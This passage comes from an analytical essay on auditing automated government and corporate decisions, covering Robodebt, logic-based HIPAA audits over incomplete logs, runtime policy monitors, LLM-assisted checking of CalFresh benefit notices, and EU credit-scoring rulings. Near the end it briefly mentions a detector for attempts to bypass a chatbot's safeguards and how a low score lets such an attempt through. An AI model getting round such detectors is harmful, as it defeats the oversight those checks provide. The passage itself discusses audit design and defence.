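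The Ombudsman considered whether the scheme was lawful and reached the wrong conclusion. The Royal Commission found that officials gave the Ombudsman the 2014 legal advice but falsely said it concerned a different proposal. They withheld the instructions given to the lawyers, which would have shown that the proposal was essentially the same. An audit trail that included those instructions could have exposed the falsehood. In 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had misled colleagues when the Cabinet proposal was being prepared. It classified both as serious corrupt conduct and cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. It referred nobody for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence.

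### Whether an explicit rule made the error easier to correct

Defenders of symbolic rules can reply that critics could at least refute Robodebt. Anyone who knew that the software divided annual income by the number of fortnights could construct the example above with pencil and paper. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) similarly argues that the harms were entirely predictable because the algorithm was comparatively simple. With a learned model, critics might have had to collect many wrong decisions before identifying a common cause.

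Some evidence supports this reply. Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017, two years before the government abandoned it. Once the government conceded the legal point, it could also identify a whole class of defective debts. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024) notes that in 2020 the government decided to reduce to zero all debts raised wholly or partly through averaging. Because it knew which rule had produced these debts, it did not need to establish each person's true fortnightly income first.

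But the error lasted from July 2015 to November 2019, and lawyers had identified it before the first debt was raised, so better explanations of the rule would not have told them anything new. The rule was explicit in the software, but it was less open to outsiders than the reply suggests. Whiteford recalls in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that in 2017 he thought "they can't possibly have done that". He could see why averaging would be wrong, but he was not certain that the department was doing it.

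The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make business rules and algorithms available for independent expert scrutiny, and that the government consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions. It also recommended that proposals to Cabinet include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation, and that tribunals publish significant first-instance decisions on social security. The last two address a problem that publishing code would not solve, since an outside expert could show that a program divides by 26 and the department could still insist that the law permits it. Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* states that the government accepted the recommendations at least in principle. That statement is weaker evidence than a published rule that someone outside the agency has checked against the Act.

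## Hospital disclosures: checking a privacy rule against an incomplete log

*A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) presents an algorithm, called reduce, that checks as much of a rule as it can against the log and returns the rest as a list of open conditions. Robodebt's software, by contrast, filled a gap in its records with an average. Garg, Jia and Datta developed reduce for the Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act. The rule governs when hospitals and other health organizations may disclose patients' information. Commercial tools at the time could flag suspicious entries in a hospital's log, but they did not help an auditor decide which were violations.

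### The Privacy Rule in logic

DeYoung, Garg and colleagues had already formalized the parts of HIPAA that deal with transmitting information, along with those of a financial privacy law. Some clauses permit a disclosure if a condition holds, and others forbid it unless a condition holds. Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, combine them as

$$(\varphi^+_1 \vee \dots \vee \varphi^+_n) \wedge (\varphi^-_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \varphi^-_m)$$

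Here $\varphi^+_1$ to $\varphi^+_n$ are the permissions that apply to a disclosure, and $\varphi^-_1$ to $\varphi^-_m$ are the restrictions. A disclosure must satisfy at least one permission and every restriction. For example, HIPAA permits disclosure for treatment, but disclosing psychotherapy notes also requires the patient's authorization, with a few exceptions.

The encoded rules consist of predicates, which are named relations such as "sends" or "consents". A predicate applied to particular people, messages and times is an atom, the smallest statement that can be true or false. A program can evaluate objective predicates from logs and databases, but a person has to evaluate subjective ones.

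| Predicate | Meaning | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| send(p1, p2, m) | p1 sends message m to p2 | objective |
| tagged(m, q, t) | m has a tag for information of type t about person q | objective |
| purp(m, u) | m has the purpose label u | objective |
| inrole(p, r) | p has role r | objective |
| consents(q, a) | q consents to action a | objective |
| purp_in(u, v) | purpose u is a special case of purpose v | subjective |
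| contains(m, q, t) | m really contains information of type t about q | subjective |
| feasible(p, t) | it is feasible to answer p's request for t now | subjective |

The paper's first example is a simplified policy in the style of HIPAA. A hospital or doctor may send a patient's protected health information only to the patient's own doctor for treatment, or with the patient's earlier consent. In logic, with "phi" for protected health information, it becomes:

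```
FOR ALL p1, p2, m, u, q, t:
  IF    send(p1, p2, m) AND purp(m, u)
        AND tagged(m, q, t) AND t is a type of phi
  THEN  (inrole(p2, doctor of q) AND purp_in(u, treatment))
        OR ONCE consents(q, p1 sends p2 information t about q)
```

"ONCE" is a temporal operator, which relates the present state of the system to earlier or later ones. The logic has several of these:

| Symbol | Meaning |
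|---|---|
| α S β | β held at some point in the past, and α has held since |
| α U β | β will hold at some point, and α holds until then |
| □ α | α holds at every past state (a second version covers the future) |
| ◇ α | α held at some past state, written ONCE above (a second version covers the future) |
| ↓x. α | α holds, with x standing for the current clock time |

The last operator lets rules express deadlines. The second example policy requires the records department to answer a patient's request for their own records as soon as feasible and within 30 days. The encoded rule stores the time of the request as τ and the time of the reply as τ′, requires τ′ ≤ τ + 30, and uses U to express that replying was not feasible before τ′.

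Before checking anything, the method replaces the temporal operators with explicit times. Every atom gains a time as its last argument, so ONCE consents(q, a) at time τ becomes "there is a recorded time τ′ ≤ τ at which consents(q, a, τ′) holds".

### Logs with three truth values

The lender's log in the opening example lacked an approval. Hospital logs have more kinds of gaps, and Garg and colleagues represent them all in the same way. A partial structure assigns each atom one of three values: true, false or unknown. The paper distinguishes four sources of unknowns:

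- Nobody has answered a question about a subjective predicate.
- The event would lie in the future, such as a reply that isn't due yet.
- Another system holds the information, for instance when the auditor has the message log but not the database of staff roles.
- The log may have missed an event or a whole point in time.

Unlike negation as failure in the nationality program, the reduce algorithm treats a consent missing from the log as unknown unless the log is complete for the relevant period. Someone has to establish separately that the log is complete, because the algorithm assumes it.

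A log can grow as new events occur or as the auditor adds records from another system. In an extension of a log, unknown atoms may become true or false, but atoms that were already true or false keep their values. If a hospital finds that it recorded someone as a patient's doctor by mistake, the corrected log is therefore not an extension of the old one, and the auditor should rerun the check from the original rule.

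### The reduce algorithm

Without "for all" and "there is", the algorithm would be trivial. It would replace each atom with true or false, or leave it unchanged if its value is unknown. But a rule about all messages covers an infinite set, since messages may contain any text, so a program can't go through them one by one.

The logic therefore requires every "for all" to have the form ∀x.(c ⊃ φ), meaning that φ must hold for every x that satisfies the restriction c. The same applies to "there is", which has the form ∃x.(c ∧ φ). The restriction may not contain subjective predicates, and only finitely many values may satisfy it in any given log. In the first policy, c is the part between IF and THEN. For a rule of the form ∀x.(c ⊃ φ), reduce proceeds as follows:

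1. It searches the log for all values of x that satisfy c.
2. For each of these values, it applies itself to φ, replacing the atoms that the log settles and keeping the others.
3. It joins the results with AND and adds a copy of the rule that covers all other values of x, in case later entries satisfy c.

For ∃x.(c ∧ φ), it joins the results with OR, since one suitable value is enough. The output is the residual policy, which an auditor can check again when the log has grown.

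A test called mode checking guarantees that step 1 finishes. For each predicate, the designer specifies which arguments a program can compute from which others. A program can find every sender, recipient and message in "send" by querying the log, and it can read the tags of any message it is given. "send(p1, p2, m) AND tagged(m, q, t)" therefore passes, because the first atom supplies the message that the second one needs. If the second atom referred to another message, m′, the test would reject the rule, because nothing would limit the search for m′. The test takes time proportional to the length of the rule.

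The paper proves three results for rules that pass, where ψ is the residual policy that reduce returns for a rule φ and a log L:

- Termination: every run of reduce finishes.
- Correctness: on every extension of L, φ is true exactly when ψ is true, and false exactly when ψ is false.
- Minimality: an atom occurs in ψ only if it occurs in φ and its value in L is unknown. (For rules with quantifiers, this counts only the atoms for values that satisfy the restrictions in L.)

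Correctness means an auditor can discard the original rule and work only with the residual, as long as the log is extended but not changed. Minimality means nobody has to answer a question whose answer is already in the log.

### A message labeled "surgery"

Suppose a hospital sends Dr. Diaz a message M at time 7. M has the purpose label "surgery" and a tag for Carol's medications, which are a type of protected health information. The staff database lists Diaz as Carol's doctor. The auditor runs the check at time 10, and the log is complete up to then except for the subjective predicates. The log contains no other message and no consent from Carol, and 7 is the only recorded time.

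Step 1 finds one set of values that satisfies the restriction, which are the hospital, Diaz, M, "surgery", Carol and medications at time 7. Step 2 evaluates the conditions after THEN:

```
inrole(Diaz, doctor of Carol, 7)      true
purp_in(surgery, treatment, 7)        unknown
consents(Carol, this disclosure, 7)   false
```

The output is then:

```
( (true AND purp_in(surgery, treatment, 7))
  OR (false OR [Carol consented at another time up to 7]) )
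AND [the same rule for all other messages]
```

The log is complete for the past, so Carol could not have consented at any other time, and the second bracket is false. The last bracket concerns only messages the hospital has yet to send. The only condition left for M is purp_in(surgery, treatment, 7), so a person must decide whether surgery counts as treatment. If it does, the disclosure complied with the policy.

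Small changes to the log can settle the matter without a person or leave more of it open.

| Change to the log | What remains for M | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| none | Does surgery count as treatment? | undecidable until someone answers |
| Carol consented at time 5 | nothing | comply |
| Diaz is not Carol's doctor | nothing | violate |
| the log may lack consents | Does surgery count as treatment, or did Carol consent earlier? | undecidable |

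The paper works through a variant of the third row and warns that the final simplification is unsound if the log is incomplete for the past. The auditor might then report a violation even though Carol had signed a consent form that nobody logged.

### A reply due within 30 days

The second policy can take several rounds. In the paper's example, the log has entries for days 1, 3 and 7, and Alice requests her medical record on day 3. The first run returns the obligation to answer her by day 33, together with the original rule for anyone else's requests. On day 11, Bob from the records department sends Alice a message. The second run finds that Bob has the right role and that the reply is in time, and leaves three questions for a person:

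- Does Bob's message contain Alice's medical record?
- Was it infeasible to reply on day 3?
- Was it infeasible to reply on day 7?

Only days 3 and 7 appear because the log records no other times between the request and the reply. If the log had an entry for every day, the auditor would have eight such questions. The rule requires a reply "as soon as feasible", but the check tests feasibility only at the times in the log.

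The residual also allows for another suitable reply by day 33, in case Bob's message turns out to be the wrong document. Suppose the auditor decides that a reply was feasible on day 7. If the log is complete up to day 11, no later reply can satisfy the rule, because it would also come after day 7. But reduce keeps the possibility of a later reply in the residual until the deadline has passed. The paper guarantees detection of a violation at the next run only for rules that refer solely to the present and past and contain no subjective predicates.

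### How much of HIPAA a program can check

Of HIPAA's 84 clauses about transmitting information, 81 fit the restricted logic directly, and the other three fit if a whole subformula is treated as one subjective predicate. Garg and colleagues estimated how much of each clause the `reduce` algorithm could evaluate after filling in the people, messages and times.

| Share of atoms evaluated automatically | Clauses |
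|---|---:|
| all | 17 |
| at least 80%, but not all | 24 |
| 50% to less than 80% | 29 |
| some, but less than 50% | 8 |
| none | 6 |

These figures assume some redesign of the hospital's systems. The 84 clauses contain 881 atoms, of which 578 are subjective. By the paper's estimate, a slight effort, such as standardizing message formats, would make 402 of these checkable by machine. That would raise the automatic share of atoms from 34% to 80%. The redesign makes a larger difference for whole clauses. Of the 17 clauses the paper lists as fully automatic, only one has no subjective atoms before the redesign. Another has 41 atoms, 37 of which are subjective until the hospital standardizes its messages.

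The table also gives each clause equal weight, although a hospital may use some every hour and others almost never. Correcting for this would require real data, according to the paper. The share of atoms also doesn't translate into a share of disclosures. A case can stay open because of one unanswered atom, as in the surgery example, or be settled by one false atom, as when the recipient isn't the patient's doctor.

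The conference version, *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011), reports an implementation with two methods for speeding up database searches. According to Datta and colleagues, the running time is polynomial in the size of the log. The paper concludes from tests on simulated logs that the program is fast enough for practical use, but such tests cannot show how many questions a hospital's auditors would have to answer each week.

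These logs are also sensitive because they show who treated whom and for what. Chowdhury, Garg and colleagues (2015), in *Equivalence-based Security for Querying Encrypted Databases*, adapted an existing audit algorithm to run on encrypted logs with low to moderate overhead. Oh, Chun and colleagues, in *Privacy-Preserving Audit for Broker-Based Health Information Exchange*, use a logic-based audit to decide which parts of an encrypted log an auditor needs to decrypt.

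### False tags and purpose labels

The sender of a message also supplies its tags, which, according to the paper, may not match the content. If a message contains Carol's medications but lacks the tag for them, it doesn't satisfy the restriction, so step 1 skips it and the auditor is never asked about it. If the tag is right but the sender gives "surgery" as the purpose for a file meant for a lawyer, the auditor only has to decide whether surgery counts as treatment. They answer yes, and the verdict is "comply".

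Datta and colleagues formalize nearly the same policy but treat purpose as subjective. Their auditor must decide whether the hospital sent each message for treatment, which the label alone cannot establish. This catches more false labels but requires a separate judgment for every message, whereas one answer about surgery applies to every message with that label. An earlier compliance checker for a medical messaging system assumed that the stated purposes and beliefs were correct.

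False purposes are a realistic concern. Datta and colleagues cite studies in which hospital employees opened the records of celebrities, relatives and neighbors out of curiosity, for money or for use in custody disputes. Since nobody can investigate every access, they also propose an algorithm that recommends how many accesses of each type to inspect. After each round of audits, it gives more weight to the allocations that led to smaller losses from inspection costs and violations. They compare it with the best fixed allocation in hindsight, for instance 40% of inspections for celebrity records and 60% for others. The average shortfall is at most about

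$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{T}}$$

where $N$ is the number of possible allocations and $T$ the number of rounds. Four times as many rounds therefore halve the bound. It holds even if employees know the method and adapt to it. However, the best fixed allocation may itself miss many violations if the budget is small.

### Open-textured terms

Even when every entry is true, some questions remain because policies use open-textured terms. HIPAA lets a hospital alert the police to a patient's death if it suspects a crime, and the second example policy depends on what is "feasible". The standard account of such terms is H. L. A. Hart's in *The Concept of Law* (1961), which discusses a rule against vehicles in a park that clearly covers cars but might not cover bicycles or roller skates. Hart argued that general terms have a core of clear cases and a margin of doubtful ones, because legislators can't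 foresee every combination of facts and haven't settled what they would want in the cases they didn't foresee. Whoever decides a doubtful case has to make a choice that the wording leaves open.

Labeling a predicate subjective does not separate easy questions from hard ones. Reduce returns the surgery question, which few people would find hard, in the same form as a question about sending records to a clinical trial, which could be treatment or research. A hospital could move the clear cases into a table of approved purposes and leave only the rest to people. Bichhawat, Fredrikson and Yang (2021), in *Automating Audit with Policy Inference*, go further and turn an auditor's answers into reusable rules, which they tested on synthetic medical records and HIPAA. This saves work, but an auditor's mistake in one case may affect many others.

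Datta and colleagues suggest replacing some judgments with checks for evidence. For example, a rule could state that a hospital is justified in believing that someone is a crime victim if that person has signed a statement saying so. A program can check for the signature, but this condition differs from the one in the statute, so someone has to decide whether the substitute is acceptable.

A language model could also answer the open questions. The case for using one is strongest when the answer is in a text, such as whether Bob's message contains Alice's medical record, because a model can read thousands of messages and a person can check a sample of its answers. The case is weaker for the clause about suspicious deaths, which depends on whether the hospital had a suspicion. A model that reads the file can judge only whether a suspicion would have been reasonable. Feasibility is also harder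 to judge because it depends on staffing and workload on a given day, which the log may not show.

In either case, the decision record should identify who or what answered each question, including the version if it was a model. Reduce treats a supplied answer as settled, and its correctness result holds only if that answer doesn't change. If a newer model answers differently, the auditor has to find every verdict that relied on the old answer. When a person answers, the auditor can at least ask for their reasons.

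### Monitors for temporal policies

Reduce searches a stored log after the fact. A monitor is faster because it reads events as they occur and keeps only the data it needs for later verdicts. *Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime* describes Reduce as a brute-force search that is less efficient than a monitor but can handle all of HIPAA's privacy requirements. The paper combines the two methods, using a monitor where possible and searching the stored log for the remaining parts of a rule.

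Many monitors use metric first-order temporal logic, which resembles the logic above but attaches time intervals to its operators. A rule can require, for example, that an approval occurred within the last 3,600 seconds. *Maris* (2025) applies one of these monitors, MonPoly, to systems in which several AI agents work together. Maris checks each action, and empty output means that the action satisfies all policies. Any other output triggers a response that the system's operator has configured.

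A checker that can report only "violation" or "no violation" has to count missing information one way or the other. If nobody logged Carol's consent, it reports a violation of any rule that requires consent. It also reports no violation of a rule prohibiting certain earlier messages when the log is missing the message that broke it. Garg and colleagues noted in 2011 that other work on enforcing policies did not allow for gaps in past information. For an auditor, allowing for these gaps remains the main advantage of reduce.

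*Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (2023), which *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors* (2026) cites, presents a monitor that returns a proof with each verdict. A separate program, verified with a proof assistant, can check the proof. That monitor handled only rules without variables, so it could not express a condition on every patient and message, but a 2024 successor extended the method to first-order rules. For a disclosure without consent, such a proof would go through the recorded times and show that there was no consent in the log at any of them. An auditor could then see which entries the verdict depends on and look for a signed form that never reached the log.

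## California food benefits: checking the stated reason against the statute

CalFresh is California's version of the federal Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). When a county ends someone's food benefits, it sends a letter called a notice of action, which is often the only part of the decision that the person sees. Federal regulations require the notice to explain the proposed action and the reason for it in easily understandable language (eCFR). Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) built a system that checks whether the stated reason fits the program's rules, without access to the software or the caseworker behind the decision.

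The USDA Food and Nutrition Service, which oversees SNAP, records a case and procedural error when a state makes a mistake in denying, terminating or suspending benefits, even if the only mistake is a missing or defective notice. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* lists California's error rate for fiscal year 2024 as 39.84%, and the anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) gives a national rate of 43.81%. These rates combine wrong decisions with faulty notices and procedures, so they don't show how many notices gave a bad reason.

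### From the manual to the solver

The rules come from Division 63 of California's Manual of Policies and Procedures, whose sections cover topics such as income, residency and student status. The system first builds a vocabulary from these rules. It extracts nouns such as "gross income" and verbs such as "exceeds", then compares each new term with the existing ones using an embedding model, which represents the meaning of a phrase as a list of numbers. If the similarity is above 0.85, the system merges the two terms, so that the rules and the notices use the same name for the same thing.

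Next, OpenAI's language model o1 translates each provision into an encoded rule, using only this vocabulary. The system stores every rule with its citation. For the gross income limit, the result is:

```
§63-409.111:  IF gross_income > limit(household_size)
              THEN NOT eligible
```

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla took their cases from published decisions from state hearings in which people appealed a county's action. Each decision contains the household's circumstances and the county's reason for its action. The system extracts facts such as income and household size from the decision and fetches the encoded rules for the provisions the county relied on. The language model then translates the county's reason into a rule of the same form.

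Finally, the solver checks whether the encoded rules, the facts, the county's reason and the outcome can be true together. If they can, the system accepts the reason as legally admissible. If they can't, the solver returns a set of conflicting rules, and the stored citations link those rules to the manual.

### A termination in San Diego

In June 2020, San Diego County told a man who lived alone that it would end his benefits. He worked 14 hours a week for $12 an hour and received $900 in unemployment benefits every two weeks. The county converted both to monthly amounts:

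```
earnings        12 × 14 × 2 × 2.167  =    728.11
unemployment    900 × 2.167          =  1,950.30
gross income                         =  2,678.41
```

The county said it terminated his benefits because his gross income exceeded the limit for a household of one, which the paper gives as $2,082. The solver finds the termination satisfiable. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla then keep the facts and the reason but change the outcome to "eligible". This contradicts the rule, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and identifies §63-409.111.

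The hearing decision gives two monthly gross income limits for a one-person household. The limit is normally $1,354, but it is $2,082 for households with a status called modified categorical eligibility. The man's income was over both, so it didn't matter which applied. It would matter for someone with an income of $1,800 a month, but the encoded rule has only one limit for each household size. The rule also omits the regulation's exception for households with an elderly or disabled member.

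### Consistent with the rule, or justified by it

Suppose the man's gross income had been $1,200 and the county had ended his benefits for the same reason. The reason would be false, because $1,200 is below both limits, but the notice would still pass with the paper's encoding. The encoded rule determines eligibility only above the limit, so ending his benefits is compatible with it and the solver returns "satisfiable". Adding the county's reason doesn't change the result, because o1 translates it into the same conditional, that a person is ineligible if their income exceeds the limit, which can be true even when the man's income is below it.

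A stronger test is whether the decision follows from the rules and facts, which logicians call entailment. With $R$ for the encoded rules, $F$ for the facts and $D$ for the decision,

$$R \wedge F \models D \quad\text{exactly when}\quad R \wedge F \wedge \neg D \text{ is unsatisfiable.}$$

The auditor therefore asks the solver the same two questions as in the lender example.

| Gross income | Rule, facts and termination | Rule, facts and "eligible" | Result |
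|---|---|---|---|
| $2,678.41 | satisfiable | unsatisfiable | the termination follows |
| $1,200 | satisfiable | satisfiable | the rule does not justify the termination |

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla already run something close to this test, since changing the outcome to "eligible" adds the negation of the county's decision. But they use this second run to create an artificial faulty notice, and judge the original notice by the first run alone. An auditor could learn much more from the same system by reading the two results together.

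The premises would have to exclude the county's own reason. Suppose the county writes in a notice that all students are ineligible. If this claim is a premise, the refusal of any student follows from it, even if the student qualifies for an exemption. But the paper's case file includes the translated reason, so the reversed decision in the San Diego case contradicts that reason, and the solver could detect the conflict without using the regulation.

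The rules and facts must also be consistent with each other, because anything follows from a contradiction. One of the rules printed in the paper causes trouble here. The manual requires students to meet an exemption in order to be eligible, but the encoded version doesn't mention eligibility:

```
as encoded:   IF student THEN has_exemption
as intended:  IF student AND NOT has_exemption THEN NOT eligible
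```

The case of a student without an exemption contradicts the first version whatever the county decides, so the solver would reject a correct refusal as well as an unlawful approval.

Approvals need another kind of rule, because a list of grounds for ineligibility can never establish that someone is eligible. A thesis on the same system contains a rule that makes everyone at or below the federal poverty level eligible, although the manual treats low income as only one requirement. Combined with the residency rule, it would make a poor applicant from the wrong county both eligible and ineligible. The thesis used this rule as a correct answer when testing how well language models formalize the manual. To justify approvals, the encoding would have to define eligibility as meeting all the requirements, and include every requirement and exception.

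### Finding the conflicting provision

When a set of statements is unsatisfiable, the contradiction usually comes from only a few of them. An unsatisfiable core is a subset that is contradictory by itself. In *Minimal unsatisfiable core extraction for SMT*, Guthmann, Strichman and Trostanetski call a core "minimal" if removing any one statement makes the rest satisfiable. In the reversed San Diego case, leaving aside the county's reason, a minimal core consists of the income rule, the man's income, the limit and the outcome "eligible". It does not include rules about residency or citizenship.

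A contradiction can have several minimal cores. If a county approves someone who has too much income and also lives in another county, the approval conflicts with both the income rule and the residency rule. A solver that returns one core will report only one of these conflicts, so an auditor should correct that problem and run the check again. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that a core may not include every violated provision, and they present it as a list of provisions that deserve attention.

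Their rules are written for the solver Z3, which doesn't minimize its cores by default. According to Z3's *Add note about minimized unsat cores to C API docs*, a setting turns minimization on, but this takes more computation. Bjørner (2025), in *Programming Z3*, explains that a core contains only statements the programmer chose to track. If the system tracks the regulations but not the facts, the auditor learns that §63-409.111 is involved but not which income figure conflicts with it. Tracking both would be more useful, since the income figure may be wrong.

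### Fifty decisions and their reversals

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla evaluated the system on 50 hearing decisions, ten in each of five categories, and paired each with a version whose outcome they had reversed. They chose decisions that rested on a single provision, so each reversed outcome violated only one rule. A result counted as accurate if the solver returned "satisfiable" for an original or "unsatisfiable" for a reversal.

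To score the search for the provision, they used F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision is the share of the returned provisions that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct provisions that the solver returned. If it returns the one correct provision and two incorrect ones, precision is 1/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.5.

| Category | Solver accuracy, originals and reversals | F1 for the provision, reversals only |
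|---|---:|---:|
| Student status | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Income | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Residency | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Citizenship | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Resources | 1.00 | 0.72 |

The solver detected every reversed income decision but had the most difficulty identifying the provision. An F1 of 0.51 could mean that it usually returned two extra provisions, or that it returned the wrong one in about half the cases, which would be harder for an auditor to deal with. The paper's finding that the cores consistently included the expected provision supports the first explanation. According to the thesis, however, the system sometimes returned a closely related clause instead.

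It is also not entirely clear which experiment the figures describe. The paper gives an overall accuracy of 0.977, although the five categories average 0.98. The thesis reports the same score in every category, but for 43 decisions that included both upheld and overturned county actions. Getting 42 of those 43 right would give an accuracy of 0.977.

Even taken at face value, the reversals are an easy test. The resulting notices amount to "your income is too high, so you are eligible", which no county is likely to send. Catching them shows that the system can translate a reason and detect when the outcome contradicts it, but it is little evidence of how the system would handle notices with a false fact, an overlooked exception or a reason too vague to check.

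A Los Angeles case reproduced in the thesis is more typical. In April 2019, the county ended a woman's benefits, saying she had not completed a semi-annual report. After she appealed, a judge found that the notice did not state the reason specifically enough and lacked specific legal citations. The county then reviewed the file again and found that she had submitted the report on time and the missing documents in April. The stated reason was therefore untrue, even though it was consistent with the decision to end her benefits.

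Suppose the relevant rule makes people ineligible if they fail to report, and the case file correctly records that she reported. The termination is still satisfiable, so the paper's test would accept it. The stronger test would show that it doesn't follow. But the correct fact came out only because she appealed. If the county had run either test on its own mistaken record before sending the notice, the termination would have passed.

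### Why audit the notice

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla argue that a notice has to be lawful whether a learned model, a decision tree or a caseworker made the decision. Auditors can check the notice without obtaining the agency's code, which would not show how caseworkers used their discretion anyway. They suggest that agencies could check notices before sending them, oversight bodies could check them routinely, and lawyers could use the results in appeals. This is a good argument for using notices as a first check, because every notice contains at least one claim to compare with the law.

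The researchers acknowledge limits to the approach. The encoding leaves out open-textured standards and discretionary judgments, and an error in translating the notice carries over into the solver's result. Real decisions often involve several interacting provisions, unlike the cases in the evaluation. Nobody has yet tested the system in an agency's daily work. The thesis adds that the manual alone doesn't reflect the appeals and court decisions that have changed how its provisions apply.

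A more basic objection is that the lawful reason given in a notice may not be the reason for the decision. Software might select the San Diego man because of a risk score and then generate a sentence about his income, and the thesis concedes that the system would treat that notice as compliant. This matters less for a rule as strict as an income limit, because if his income really is too high, he is ineligible regardless of why the software picked him. But the notice can't show why the county reviewed his file and not his neighbour's, and where officials have discretion, an acceptable reason can hide an unlawful one. The problem is greater with learned models, whose explanations may only approximate how they work. A Robodebt letter could also have passed the check if the case file had contained the averaged income as a fact.

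An audit of outcomes can reveal errors behind a plausible reason. Escher and Banovic (2020), in *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology*, examined Pennsylvania's "Do I Qualify?" website, which tells households whether they are likely to be eligible for benefits. They submitted 68,983 households modeled on census data and compared the answers with rules that a legally trained researcher had encoded. The website found no household eligible for subsidized child care, although at least 3,198 (4.6%) were eligible under the encoded rules. For food benefits, it counted $5,000 earned by a 16-year-old, which put his family of four over the $41,200 limit. The rules exclude a child's earnings if the child attends school and lives with a parent. If a county's software made the same mistake, the county's notice would give excess income as the reason. A check of that reason would miss the error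 unless the case file listed the son's earnings separately.

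## Credit scoring in Europe: records of a decision made by a learned model

A Californian notice of action gives a reason that an auditor can compare with the manual, but a credit agency may supply only a number. The agency calculates this score with a statistical model, often one learned from past borrowers' data, and no statute specifies what a given person's score should be. Two European court cases dealt with how much people can find out about a score after a company has turned them down because of it.

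### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified in court papers as CK, after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her insufficiently creditworthy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide it, but the company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her.

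It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score, which suggested that her credit standing was very good. In October 2019, a federal court found that the company had infringed the GDPR. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that decision, declined to do so even though the company had disclosed nothing more. CK sued again, and the court in Vienna asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed:

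- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address or sex
- the formula that produced the score
- the value CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the information. With all this, an auditor could have recalculated her score by hand.

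The Vienna court referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that a person can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, but it may be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. The judges did not adopt the expert's list as a general minimum. If the Vienna court confirms that the real assessment differed from the favourable one CK received, the company also has to explain the difference. In such cases, the CJEU only interprets the law and leaves the dispute to the national court (*Automated credit assessment*, CJEU press release, 2025).

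An explanation of this kind helps a customer more than an auditor. Suppose the agency tells CK that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. She can understand this and contest it, but only someone who can rerun the model with the changed figure can verify it. The expert's list would allow verification but would be of little use to most customers. An agency therefore needs to keep a much fuller record than the explanation it sends.

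Trade secrets can limit what the customer sees, but they do not put the model beyond checking. A company that claims secrecy has to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much to pass on. Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. (Cryptographic proofs about a secret model, a technique related to the one in the visa lottery case below, could allow some checks without disclosure.)

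### Why a score can count as a decision

The GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A credit agency can argue that it only supplies a score and that the bank or phone company makes the decision. The German agency SCHUFA took this position with a woman, OQ, after a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its methods in general terms, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose which elements it used and how it weighted them.

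In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when a consumer's score is too low. If only the refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, the company that calculated her score, and the lender generally wouldn't have the information to give her one. An auditor examining the lender's decision record lacks the same information, because the record begins with a score that another company calculated.

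The ruling also means that such scoring is prohibited unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. The German court seriously doubted that Germany's scoring law qualifies, and the CJEU left that question for it to decide.

Decision records can help show how strongly a lender draws on a score. A bank might claim that its staff treat the score as one factor among many. That claim is hard to believe if the records show that the bank refused 980 of the last 1,000 applicants below a certain score and almost nobody above it.

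### What the record contains

In the opening section, a model gave an applicant a risk score of 0.31, and an encoded rule refused any loan above 0.25. A good decision record of that refusal might look like this:

```
inputs       income 3,000; debt 1,350; 8 months in current job
score        0.31                                  (model version 7)
rule         IF score > 0.25 THEN outcome = refuse (rules version 3)
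derivation   0.31 > 0.25, therefore refuse
outcome      refuse
```

The score enters the derivation as a fact, just as the income did in the lender's simpler system. An auditor can confirm that 0.25 was the threshold on that day and that the refusal follows. If the lender has kept the model and the inputs, the auditor can also rerun the model and check that it returns 0.31. This check won't reveal a fault in the model, because a faulty model will return the same faulty score every time.

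*From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* describes close to the best possible record of what happens after a model produces a score. Its compiler generates the decision logic and the trace from the same source, so the trace cannot describe a different decision tree from the one that ran. The trace still doesn't show whether the score was right. If a detector for attempts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards gives a genuine attempt a score of only 0.05, the system lets the request through and the trace shows nothing wrong. Similarly, a credit agency that mixes up two people with the same name can produce an orderly record of an unjustified refusal. The paper's sample trace also omits the thresholds and the detectors' versions, which an auditor would have to retrieve separately.

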